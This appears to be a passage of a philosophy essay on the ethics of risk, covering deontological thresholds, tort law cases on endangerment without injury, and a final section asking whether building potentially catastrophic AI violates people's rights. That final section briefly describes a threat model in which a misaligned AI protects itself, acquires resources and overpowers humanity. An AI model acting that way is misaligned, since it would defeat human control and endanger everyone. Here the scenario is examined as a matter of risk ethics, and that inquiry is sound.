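Let *p* be the probability that he promised. If he paints, he gets the first result with probability *p* and the third otherwise. If he goes to the game, he gets the second with probability 1 − *p* and the fourth otherwise. Painting is always more likely than the game to bring at least the third result. It is at least as likely to bring the second or better if *p* ≥ 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is at least 0.5. Painting is then at least as likely as the game to reach every level, and more likely to reach some of them. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it is hard to see what reason he could have for choosing the game.

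This gives a principled threshold of 50 per cent, at least when the agent is sure which option he would otherwise prefer. But the argument applies the same threshold to every absolute duty. A 50 per cent threshold may be reasonable for a forgotten promise, but a judge surely can't sentence someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that stricter principles may apply to more serious wrongs. His argument therefore shows that the threshold can't be higher than 50 per cent in such cases, but not how much lower it should be. It also leaves the two-skier problem unsolved.

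### Judging the risk to each person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) try to keep the threshold and avoid the paradox. They suppose that the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier could object to being shot if his own chance of being innocent were above 5 per cent, but neither chance is that high. No individual faces the combined risk of 5.91 per cent, so no one can object to it, and on this view shooting both is permissible.

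This deals neatly with the skiers. It also fits the way most people think about courts, which will certainly punish some innocent people but give each innocent defendant only a small chance of being one of them. Huemer replies that the paradox can return when two acts threaten the same person, since their risks to that person can add up to more than the threshold. He adds a more serious objection, in which the threshold is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a war in any of three ways:

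| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person, or chance that a target is innocent | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, picked at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Only the first tactic exceeds the threshold, so the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother. This case has the same structure as the river case.

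Aboodi and colleagues could answer part of this by applying the threshold only to doubt about whether a target is innocent, as in the skiers case. The soldier who destroys a city knows that everyone he kills will be innocent and is unsure only who they will be, so an absolute prohibition would then rule out destroying it. But this doesn't help with the building, where the doubt is about innocence. Either all 500 people are innocent or none are, so each has the same complaint as if he were alone, and under the theory the other 499 make no difference.

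Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, gives a similar counterexample in which the driver does not intend to kill anyone. Driving to a shop will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, no greater than an ordinary passenger's, but nobody may make that trip to buy running shoes. Tenenbaum seems right that the trip is impermissible because the driver will have wronged anyone the virus kills, and knew that there would be such a person.

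### Whole plans or single choices

Another reply applies the threshold to the combined risk of everything a person does. Someone who has shot the first skier has used up most of the permitted risk and may not shoot the second. This removes the contradiction, but Huemer shows that it makes criminal justice impossible. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. If every conviction carries that risk, the chance that the courts have punished at least one innocent person passes 5 per cent after 1,026 convictions.

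It is also unclear whose acts to count. If everyone's acts count, each conviction anywhere makes the next one harder to justify. If only one's own acts count, a juror who once helped convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need to be about 99 per cent sure of guilt, while a new juror would need to be only 95 per cent sure. Both rules are unfair to defendants, because their treatment would depend on other people's trials.

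Tarsney instead judges each choice separately. He argues that this suits deontology, which forbids telling one lie now even to avoid telling five later. If wrongs in different choices don't trade off against one another, there is no reason to add up their risks, so a person who may shoot each skier, considered separately, may shoot both.

Jackson and Smith anticipated something like this. They imagine a marksman good enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 5.91 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, and it would be absurd to allow him to use two bullets but not one. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices, because he can control separately whether each skier dies. Tarsney compares this to a machine with a button that both tells a friend a white lie and steals money for charity. If other buttons do only one of these things,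 pressing the combined button makes two choices at once.

But if the marksman can't shoot the skiers separately, he must either kill both with one bullet or let all twenty people die. He then faces a single decision, and the threshold forbids the shot. The same shot, with the same results, would have been permissible if he had also been able to hit them one at a time. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

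Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a theory that judges each act without looking at the alternatives cannot do three things at once: set a fixed limit on how risky an act may be, allow some risks of wrongdoing, and treat a series of acts in the same way as a single act with the same possible results and probabilities. This holds whether the limit applies to probability, expected value or some other measure of risk. An absolutist can avoid the problem by forbidding any act that involves more wrongdoing than some available alternative, whatever the act's benefits.

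A simple version of this comparative rule has no threshold and always permits at least one option. But it lets the slightest difference in risk outweigh any benefit. Shooting the skier carries more risk of killing an innocent person than holding fire, so the rule forbids it unless letting the ten die is also a wrong. Making toast is slightly riskier for the neighbours than eating the bread untoasted, so the rule forbids that too, unless some risks don't count as wrongs at all.

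### Strong constraints with a finite weight

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute prohibitions. If the certainty of breaking a rule counts against an act with a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of breaking it counts against the act with a weight of *p* × *W*. Absolutists can't use this formula, because 3 per cent of an infinite weight is still infinite.

Suppose that intentionally killing an innocent person is as weighty as letting 100 people die. With a 3 per cent chance that the skier is innocent, the weight against shooting is 0.03 × 100 = 3 lives, and the weight in favour is 10. For shooting both skiers, the weights are 6 against and 20 in favour. The two-act problem disappears because the benefits add up along with the risks. Shooting still becomes wrong when the chance of innocence reaches 10 per cent, but this threshold follows from the stakes, so nobody has to choose it.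 If fifty people were in the avalanche's path, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

Severity surely matters as well as probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents an example of Jackson's in which a doctor is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the others is better. If she only minimised her chance of failing to prescribe the best drug, she would prescribe B or C.

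The philosopher Seth Lazar has developed this approach into a decision theory for deontologists. According to his article *Duty and Doubt*, such a theory must preserve the idea that people are not generally required to bring about the best outcome, and are sometimes required not to. For example, they may not break a promise to stop other people from breaking more promises, because each person's first concern must be with their own wrongdoing. Discounting by probability can respect this if the weight attaches to the agent's *own* breach of duty. With the weights above, someone who could prevent five murders by killing an innocent person would still have to refrain, since 100 is more than 5.

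The drawback is that this approach permits killing someone who is certainly innocent if that saves enough lives, in this case just over 100. Most people who believe in constraints already accept that there is some such number, so for them this isn't a large drawback. Tarsney nevertheless thinks that the approach gives up most of what made deontology distinctive, and that it is less appealing than either utilitarianism or Kant's view because it lacks their simplicity. That seems too harsh. A utilitarian would shoot the skier even if he were certainly innocent, since one death is better than ten, while the weighted constraint forbids shooting him whenever the chance that he is innocent is above 10 per cent.

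A better objection is that on Huemer's version, enough of *any* good can outweigh a constraint. The enjoyment of enough television viewers could then justify a game of Russian roulette, as it could if McCarthy's theory simply added up all the benefits. Limited aggregation avoids this by restricting which goods may count against a death.

### Does multiplying misread the rules?

Tenenbaum thinks the whole method of weighting by probability is mistaken. It makes sense for consequentialists to multiply each value by its probability, because they are trying to produce as much value as possible. Deontologists don't have that aim, so it is unclear what the product would measure for them. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, an act with a one-in-ten chance of being a lie isn't obviously a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

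On Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to types of intentional act, and people can usually do something intentionally only if they know they are doing it. Ignorance therefore changes which acts are open to them. Suppose a man knows he promised his wife something but can't remember what. Yogurt is the most likely possibility, but still not very likely. Tenenbaum denies that the man must buy yogurt just because doing so has the highest expected value in terms of keeping promises. The rule requires him to find out what he promised. If he can't, he can no longer keep that promise intentionally, although he may owe his wife an apology.

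Risky acts then need rules of their own. Tenenbaum gives two examples: one may endanger a life only for a very significant good, and one may impose trivial risks for small goods. He doesn't think "endangering" is shorthand for a range of probabilities. A mediocre driver who is a terrible shot might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres, but only the shooting would count as endangering him. This is the strongest part of Tenenbaum's case, because multiplying harm by probability gives the wrong answer in such cases. It is close to Martin Smith's point about the diluted game of roulette.

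Tenenbaum's account of knowledge is less convincing. He imagines charging children $20 to pet a llama that he knows doesn't spit. He then learns that one girl has an allergy, and that llama spit would leave her in agony for life. He should now turn her away, although he has learned nothing new about the llama. Multiplying probability by harm explains this easily, since the probability is the same and the harm is much worse. Tenenbaum has to say that once the stakes rise he no longer *knows* that the llama won't spit, which is a disputed claim about knowledge. The skier case raises a similar difficulty. If a 3 per cent chance of innocence prevents the marksman from knowing that the skier is a murderer, the rule will forbid most defensive killing after all.

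A rule based on knowledge avoids adding up probabilities, but it has its own version of the two-act problem. A soldier may know each time he fires that his target is an enemy fighter, but he can't know before a long war that he will never kill a civilian. Tenenbaum argues that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole, a consequence that Huemer finds absurd.

Tenenbaum gives the example of an office worker who brings a dog to work. One colleague has a serious allergy, but the dog will harm her only if the lift breaks down with both of them inside. An occasional ride is fine, and if she were harmed, the owner could truthfully call it a tragic coincidence. Then the company makes him its lift operator, and he and the dog ride up and down all day. Each trip is as safe as before, but he could no longer call the harm a coincidence. Tenenbaum compares this to cycling, where someone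 might sensibly ride to one concert but decide against commuting on the same road for ten years.

This is a plausible description of habits, and it may also apply to repeated releases of a risky AI system. It works less well for the skiers, where there are only two acts and each would save ten people. It also doesn't explain why some series are acceptable. Tenenbaum says that founding a system of courts is a different kind of act from holding one trial, whereas firing six revolvers at someone, with one bullet in each, is much the same as firing one revolver with four of its six chambers loaded. That is true, but a court system that convicted mostly innocent people would also be a different kind of act from a trial, and nobody would accept it. Ordinary courts are presumably acceptable because they do a great deal of good and make few mistakes, which sounds like weighing benefits against harms.

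### Barbara Fried's challenge

Barbara Fried expects every such theory to end there. In her view, non-consequentialists have overlooked that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the result is known. A rule that tells people what to do must use what they can know before they act, when nearly everything they do might hurt someone.

She imagines a vaccine that prevents AIDS but carries a low risk of a fatal reaction. A regulator compares the expected costs and benefits and approves it. In the first year it saves thousands of people and kills one, whose family sues. Suppose the court finds that the company broke a "duty not to injure". If this means only that the company must pay the family, the ruling doesn't conflict with the regulator's decision. If it means that the company should never have sold the vaccine, the company must stop selling it, and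 thousands of people will die.

Barbara Fried argues that softer standards have the same problem, because the meaning of phrases such as "reasonable precautions" and "undue risk" depends on the same comparison. She gives the example of Charles Fried, who held that whether a risk is undue depends on the good at stake and on how likely and how serious the harm is. He added that it is absolutely wrong to go against the result of this weighing. She observes that any welfarist could accept a right of that sort.

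Non-consequentialists should concede much of this. Nobody can run a vaccination programme without accepting some deaths, and an absolute prohibition on causing them would be a disaster. But some of Fried's conclusion follows from her very broad definition of aggregation. She also sets aside intended harms, where constraints such as the one protecting the skier differ most from cost-benefit analysis. And she accepts that contractualism can justify a different scheme of regulation than standard cost-benefit analysis would.

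The best answer is to show such a difference in a case of the kind she cares about. Suppose there are two ways to make enough of the vaccine for a million people. With the first, each person who takes the vaccine has a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal reaction. The second makes a perfectly safe vaccine, but fumes from the factory give each of 900 neighbours a one-in-1,000 risk of death, and none of the neighbours needs the vaccine. The expected number of deaths is 1 for the first method and 0.9 for the second, so if the methods cost the same, cost-benefit analysis favours the second. Someone who thinks a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it will favour the first, because everyone it endangers also gains from it.

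This alternative is coherent and gives a definite verdict on a useful activity that harms people unintentionally. It still compares burdens with benefits, but the first step is to determine whether each person's risk is worthwhile for that person, before adding anything up across people. Fried could reply that numbers must matter eventually. If the first method would kill 1,000 people instead of one, hardly anyone would insist on it to spare the neighbours. Her opponents can accept this, but they must then say how many extra deaths are too many, and none of the theories above supplies that number.

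## Does tort law treat endangering someone as a wrong when no injury follows?

Tort law is the part of private law that lets people sue for wrongs other than breaches of contract. Most suits over risky conduct allege negligence. The person suing generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury that led to damage of a kind the law recognises. Without such damage there is no negligence claim, however bad the conduct was. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2009) repeated in a case about smokers that "negligence in the abstract does not support a cause of action".

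This rule gives an odd result for the two drivers who take a bend at the same reckless speed. If one hits a cyclist and causes $5 million of losses, that driver owes $5 million, while the other, who misses a cyclist by a metre, owes nothing.

Some other torts don't require damage. A person who walks across someone's field without permission commits trespass even if they do no harm, and a court can award nominal damages, a token sum to acknowledge the infringement. Touching someone against their will can be battery even if it doesn't hurt. Pointing a revolver at someone is assault if they see it and expect to be shot. But the victim in the roulette case is asleep and untouched, so none of these torts applies, and the sleeper apparently has no claim for damages. If tort law is a good guide to people's moral rights, this counts in favour of Thomson's view that the player infringes no right of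 the sleeper's.

### Repairing a loss

Many legal philosophers explain the damage requirement by corrective justice, the principle that someone who wrongfully injures another must repair the loss. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who compared the judge to someone making two unequal lines equal.

For Ernest Weinrib, a negligent injury is a single wrong that one person does and another suffers. If carelessness hurts nobody, no one has suffered the wrong, so no particular person can demand repair. Arthur Ripstein starts from people's rights to their own bodies and property. On his view, a careless driver wrongs a cyclist by damaging the cyclist's body or property, but a near miss leaves the cyclist with everything they had a right to. Adar and Perry propose abolishing the harm requirement in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023), but they quote several scholars who treat it as a general feature of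 tort law, including Jules Coleman, who places liability for "wrongful losses" at the core of the subject.

Corrective justice makes the case of the two drivers less puzzling, because the amount each driver owes depends on the loss they caused, not on how careless they were. If two guests each leave a borrowed cup on the edge of a table and one cup falls, only one guest has a cup to replace.

But the principle only covers what people owe after a wrongful injury, so it can't show that endangering someone is not also a wrong. Barbara Fried points out that the state must decide separately which risks to allow and who should bear the costs of the resulting harm. She thinks corrective-justice theorists have mostly addressed the second question and said little about what makes a risky act wrongful.

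### Charging for the risk

In 1990 the legal scholar Christopher Schroeder argued that corrective justice can support liability for increasing a risk, even if no harm follows. Drivers control how fast they take a bend but not whether a cyclist is just around it. If people are to be held responsible for their own actions, their responsibility should therefore depend on the risk they create. By that measure, two drivers who take the same bend equally fast are equally responsible, even if only one of them hits a cyclist.

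Suppose 1,000 drivers each take the bend recklessly, each exposing a different cyclist to a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5 million injury. Each driver then imposes an expected loss of $5,000, and on average one cyclist is injured.

| Rule | Each driver who misses pays | The driver who hits pays | The injured cyclist gets | Each uninjured cyclist gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | $0 | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
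| Pay the person exposed | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Pay into a common fund | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5 million | $0 |

Paying every cyclist who was put at risk treats the drivers equally but leaves the injured cyclist $4,995,000 short. A common fund paid for by the careless drivers avoids this shortfall. Compulsory motor insurance already works somewhat like such a fund, except that careful drivers contribute too. But the fund still pays nothing to the 999 uninjured cyclists, which is strange if the drivers wronged each of them.

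McCarthy replies that those cyclists do receive a guarantee of full payment if they are hurt. He calls this the Natural Lottery Rule and contrasts it with a Direct Payment Rule, under which anyone who imposes a risk pays the person exposed to it. Like Nozick's two payment policies, the two rules cost the same on average, so the guarantee and the direct payment are each worth $5,000 to a cyclist beforehand.

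He prefers the Natural Lottery Rule because it is much easier to follow. For a one-in-10,000 risk, direct payment would require 10,000 times as many payments in the long run. The guarantee also works without anyone knowing the probability, because a promise to cover the whole loss is enough, however likely it was.

If this is right, people's right against risk partly explains why negligence law takes the form it does. A driver who misses a cyclist pays nothing, but the cyclist still had a guarantee of compensation if hit.

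But the guarantee is often worth less than McCarthy's argument needs, and not only when the driver is uninsured or the victim dies. In Hansson's leukaemia example, a chemical raises the number of cases among 1,000 people from about ten to about fifteen, so the chance that it caused any given patient's illness is only one in three. Claimants normally have to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused their illness, so all fifteen would lose, and the exposed people never had a guarantee worth anything. Schroeder's approach works much better here. If each case is a $1 million loss, the polluter has imposed an expected loss of $5,000 on each of the 1,000 people, and charging for that would raise $5 million, enough to cover the five extra cases.

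The Natural Lottery Rule also requires more compensation than negligence law does. McCarthy thinks that even permissible risks infringe rights, so a careful driver who injures someone should generally have to pay. Under negligence law, a driver who took reasonable care usually owes nothing.

### Whose risks call for payment?

In 1972, George Fletcher proposed a way to tell these cases apart. He held that victims are entitled to compensation for injuries caused by nonreciprocal risks, which are greater in degree and different in order from those the victims impose on the defendant. A pilot whose plane crashes into a house should pay even if he flew carefully, because people in houses pose no comparable danger to pilots. If two planes collide in mid-air, each pilot exposed the other to much the same risk, so a claim succeeds only if one of them increased that risk by flying badly.

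Fletcher's principle fits the law's treatment of activities such as blasting, where people are often liable for injuries however careful they were. It also suggests why careful drivers needn't compensate another motorist they injure. Each was already free to endanger the other, much as in Hansson's fair exchange of risks. But pedestrians who never drive don't share in that exchange, so the principle seems to make even careful drivers liable to them, which negligence law generally doesn't.

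Fletcher's theory also leaves open whether the exposure is itself a wrong. People under a flight path receive no compensation until a plane crashes, but if the one-sided danger is unfair, it was unfair from the first flight. Fletcher could borrow McCarthy's answer that the pilot's liability for any crash is what the householders get in return for bearing the risk. His theory would then identify which risks require a guarantee of compensation, and McCarthy's would explain why that guarantee is owed before anyone is hurt.

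### A duty not to injure

In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) reject claims based on risk alone. They argue that there are no inchoate torts, meaning incomplete wrongs comparable to the crime of attempted murder. Negligence law imposes duties to take care not to injure people, but no separate duty to avoid creating risks. They see tort law as a system of civil recourse, which gives people who have been wronged a way to act against the wrongdoer. This explains the lack of inchoate torts better than the economic theory that tort law exists to deter dangerous conduct, because deterring reckless driving would be a reason to make drivers pay for near misses too.

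Their position is the legal counterpart of Thomson's, on which people have a claim against being harmed but no further claim against being put at risk. It describes the law of negligence more accurately than Schroeder's does. It is weaker as an argument about morality, because a driver who speeds past a cyclist has failed to take care whether or not the cyclist is hurt. The dispute is about whether this failure wrongs the cyclist, and describing the duty as a duty not to injure doesn't settle it.

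Stephen Perry (not the Perry of Adar and Perry) also argues that being at risk doesn't damage anyone's interests. As in his toxin example, a figure for a group may be little guide to any one member's risk, and belonging to the group doesn't make a person's life worse. The only harm is the cancer itself, if a member develops it. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, also concludes that risk alone doesn't set back an interest, and adds that neither utilitarian nor justice-based theories of private law justify compensating people for it.

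This is a good reason to doubt that people at risk have suffered a loss, but not to doubt that they have a right, since a harmless trespass violates the owner's right without setting back the owner's interests. Perry can accept this, because he thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right.

### Exposure without illness

Courts have considered these questions mostly in cases about toxic substances, which can take decades to make anyone ill. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the claim of Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter. For three years, he spent about an hour each working day removing old insulation, which often covered him in asbestos dust. One of his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at 1 to 5 per cent, and the other at 1 to 3 per cent. The low end of both estimates is a thousand times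 the risk that McCarthy counts as high.

The railroad admitted that it had negligently exposed Buckley to asbestos. But he was healthy, and the court held that he couldn't recover damages for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms. Its reasons were largely practical. Judges and juries would struggle to tell real distress from exaggeration. Buckley, for example, had complained about the asbestos but had kept smoking and stayed in the job when he could have transferred. One study had estimated that 21 million Americans had encountered asbestos at work, and the court worried that paying healthy people for their fear might leave less money for those who later fell ill.

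Buckley had also asked for the cost of extra medical checkups, at $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200 in total. People injured by asbestos had been settling with one group of manufacturers for about $12,500 on average. The court refused to allow a lump sum, partly because employers or insurers might already pay for the tests. It left open whether a more limited remedy might be acceptable.

Tort law sometimes compensates people for near misses. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted, many states let a person recover for fright if someone's carelessness put them in immediate danger of physical harm, for example when a train narrowly missed them. But the harm being compensated is the fright, so a person who never noticed the train would get nothing. Goldberg and Zipursky regard such claims as closely related to assault.

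In 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided a group of cases usually called *Rothwell*, in which asbestos had given the claimants pleural plaques. Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)* describes these as patches of thickening on the membrane covering the lungs. Plaques rarely cause symptoms and don't necessarily lead to any other disease. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords*, the judges overturned 20 years of settled practice by refusing compensation. They accepted that plaques could be described as an injury, but held that only a harmful injury counts as damage.

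The claimants also relied on their risk of future disease and their anxiety about it. The legal scholar Robert Stevens, in an email exchange with Oliphant (*Johnston v NEI*, 2007), summarised the court as holding that neither the risk nor the anxiety is grounds for a claim, and that combining several things that aren't grounds for a claim doesn't create one. One claimant had become psychiatrically ill from worry, which can count as damage. Thompsons' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim* explains that he lost too because the risk would not have caused such an illness in a person of reasonable fortitude. The Scottish Parliament responded in 2009 with an act that made plaques grounds for damages again in Scotland, and Northern Ireland followed in 2011.

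The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court was more generous in *Donovan v. Philip Morris*. The plaintiffs were long-term Marlboro smokers, aged fifty or over, who didn't have lung cancer. They said Philip Morris could have sold a cigarette with far fewer carcinogens, and they wanted the company to provide regular chest scans that could find a tumour while it was still curable. Philip Morris replied that the plaintiffs had no injury with objective symptoms.

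The court held that the smokers didn't need one. If someone carelessly hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can recover the cost of tests for internal bleeding even if the tests find nothing. By the same reasoning, the smokers could recover the cost of scans if they proved that the company's negligence had caused at least subcellular changes that substantially increased their risk of serious disease. They also had to show that an effective test existed, that early treatment would significantly reduce the danger, and that doctors would consider the test reasonably necessary.

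Even this ruling doesn't compensate anyone just for being at risk. The smokers' damage was the cost of the scans, and the court did not decide the case of someone who had been exposed to a carcinogen but whose cells hadn't changed. *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2010), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, observes that medical progress has made present illness harder to distinguish from the risk of future illness. That seems right, and it explains why the court could broaden the idea of an injury while still requiring one.

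Other American courts have been less willing to do so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Norfolk v. Ayers* cites courts in Texas and Alabama that relied on the Buckley decision to reject claims by people who weren't yet ill. A proposed part of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, would instead let people recover monitoring costs without a present injury if they had faced a significantly increased risk of a serious disease. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, criticise the proposal as a break with the traditional basis of liability.

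The U.S. Supreme Court considered a different kind of risk in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists because their names matched names on a government list. It sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses. Another 6,332 had the same alert in their files but couldn't prove that TransUnion had shown it to anyone. By five votes to four, the court held that only the first group could seek damages for the company's careless procedures, because federal courts may hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete harm.

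The majority compared the second group to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which it said would ordinarily be a cause for celebration, not a lawsuit. It added that many of the 6,332 might first learn of their supposed injury when they received a cheque. The victim of the roulette is in the same position. But the decision concerns the constitutional powers of federal courts, not what people owe one another. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that courts had traditionally let people sue over a violation of their private rights without proving further damage.

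### Acting before anyone is hurt

In TransUnion, the U.S. Supreme Court majority distinguished damages from injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it. It said that a person at risk may seek an injunction if the danger is sufficiently imminent and substantial. In 1981, for example, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a hazardous-waste site that a company had built above an abandoned mine in the village of Wilsonville. The company also had to dig up the waste, partly because it might harm the villagers in the future.

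Injunctions are better evidence of a right against risk than a ban on dangerous conduct would be, because the people in danger can seek an injunction themselves. Those who think people have a right only against injury can reply that the court is protecting that right in advance. Goldberg and Zipursky take a similar view of medical monitoring, which they see as court-ordered help before a tort is complete, not as damages for a completed one. The reply explains why the villagers could stop the company, but not what complaint they would have if they learned of the danger only after it had passed, when an injunction would be useless.

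Criminal law can still apply when no injury follows. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. It presumes danger and recklessness whenever someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, even if they believe it is unloaded. The roulette player is therefore guilty even if the chamber was empty and the sleeper never found out.

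Luck still affects the punishment. In 1946 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the murder conviction of a 17-year-old who had killed a younger friend in a game he called Russian poker. If the gun hadn't gone off, he would have faced a much less serious charge, if any. McCarthy defends such differences in punishment by extending his Natural Lottery Rule. Suppose that everyone who plays Russian roulette gets a year in prison, or 13 years if the gun fires. With one bullet in six chambers, each player's expected sentence is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 13 = 3 years. The law then treats equally dangerous acts equally at the moment people choose them, though this may not satisfy a player who serves 13 years.

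### Rights without damages

An old legal maxim holds that where there is a right, there is a remedy. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Recognizing Wrongs*, Goldberg and Zipursky treat a version of this principle as the idea behind tort law. It seems to follow that if the cyclist has no remedy for a near miss, she had no right against it. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court takes nearly this view of negligence, holding that careless conduct invades nobody's rights until it does legal damage.

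But damages are only one kind of remedy, and they are poorly suited to a wrong that causes no loss. Injunctions protect people who are still in danger, and the sleeper or a bystander may use defensive force against the roulette player. So even if we accept the maxim as a principle of morality as well as law, it doesn't show that the right is missing.

Courts also refuse damages for reasons unrelated to whether anyone was wronged. The majority in the asbestos case said that Buckley had "suffered wrong at the hands of a negligent employer", but denied him damages because of the effects that allowing a new kind of claim would have on other people and the legal system. Those are sensible reasons for a court to consider, but they don't count against the view that he had a right.

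Oliphant asked what losses the workers with pleural plaques could have recovered by suing in contract. In English law, a breach of contract entitles the claimant to at least nominal damages, even without proof of loss. So an employer who breaks a contractual duty to keep workers safe may owe a healthy worker a token sum, though the same carelessness gives that worker no claim in negligence. It is hard to believe that the employer's moral duties to the worker differ between contract and negligence in this way.

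Barbara Fried warns against drawing moral conclusions from tort law for a similar reason. Tort law is only one part of how the state controls dangerous conduct, and people who study it alone can mistake practical arrangements for moral commitments. The warning also applies to the argument that endangerment offences prove a right against being endangered, since a legislature might create such an offence just to prevent deaths.

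The law therefore can't settle the dispute between Thomson and McCarthy, but it does weaken one argument against McCarthy. He reports that Thomson took the lack of any duty to pay people who escape unharmed as a good reason to reject the Risk Thesis. But the Natural Lottery Rule or the costs of litigation could explain why nobody pays them, and neither explanation implies that the sleeper has no right. A court could even recognise such a right by awarding nominal damages of a dollar, as it can when someone walks across another person's field without harming it.

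## Does building potentially catastrophic AI violate people's rights?

Most of the cases so far involved risks to one person or one town, but some researchers think that the companies developing artificial intelligence are endangering everyone alive. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and about alignment, the unsolved problem of giving such a system goals that people would want it to have. They argue that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, so one with the wrong goals could come into conflict with humanity and win.

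### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares an AI developer to a taxi driver. A passenger is riding with two close relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström argues that the company's CEO, Sam Altman, faced a similar choice. Releasing the model would give millions of people a useful product, at some risk that it would take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone.

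The cases differ in three ways. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver asks the passengers, while Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people affected. Häggström thinks each difference strengthens Altman's duty to hold back. I doubt that the higher stakes do, since AI might also do people much more good than a taxi ride that saves five minutes.

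The closest precedent Häggström gives is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on the question still called further work highly desirable. We now know that the explosion couldn't have ignited the atmosphere, so the test resembles Russian roulette with a broken firing pin. By the same reasoning, past AI releases weren't necessarily permissible just because nobody has died in an AI takeover.

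Häggström accepts that some risks of extinction are too small to matter. He wouldn't object to a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which he thinks is probably lower than the chance that crossing a street starts a global catastrophe. He calls the risk of extinction that someone would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", a term the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined while working at OpenAI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson defines it more narrowly, as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says that it might be as high as 2 per cent.

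A Faust parameter describes one person's attitude to risk, so it doesn't determine what that person may do to others. Someone who would play Russian roulette for a large enough prize still must not play it on a sleeping housemate. We also have reason to expect developers to accept too much risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks.

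A much smaller risk can still look unacceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a large number for one product. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't think it settles the question, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to strange conclusions. For example, if the harm includes the loss of 10¹⁶ possible future people, the same one-in-a-million chance amounts to ten billion expected deaths. Häggström prefers to argue from the lives of people who already exist. Rights theorists have a separate reason to focus on existing people, since people who never come to exist have no rights. The loss of humanity's future may still be a strong reason against taking the risk, though not a rights-based one.

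### Decker's driver

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that deontologists can't oppose the development of AGI without hypocrisy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Building it might kill people, but so might many everyday acts. Someone who drives to work may run a person over, and someone who plays outside may catch a disease that wipes out humanity. Deontologists who allow these acts can't object to AGI merely because it endangers people. If they object only when the risk is high enough, Decker thinks they have become consequentialists, because they are arguing about numbers.

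This is the paralysis objection turned against critics of AI, and it is partly right. Anyone who says that no risk of extinction is ever permissible, however small, would also have to give up ordinary activities such as driving. But giving weight to probabilities doesn't make someone a consequentialist, because consequentialists think that *only* outcomes matter. McCarthy uses probabilities to measure the strength of each person's claim, and he can still deny that the pleasure of a large audience justifies a game of Russian roulette. The risks Decker compares also differ greatly in size, since a 1 per cent risk of death is 500 million times the one-in-50-billion risk from the ten-mile drive.

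Decker also argues that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were going to happen anyway, and that AGI is the only plausible way to prevent them. If the first claim showed that causing extinction violates no one's rights, it would show the same about murder, since every murder brings forward a death that would have happened eventually. The fact that the sleeper will die someday doesn't excuse the roulette player either. Decker adds that death doesn't matter to people once they are dead. If that makes extinction less bad, it should also make escaping death less valuable, which weakens his case for AGI.

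His best argument rests on his belief that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Their consent would fully answer the rights objection, but nobody has asked them for it.

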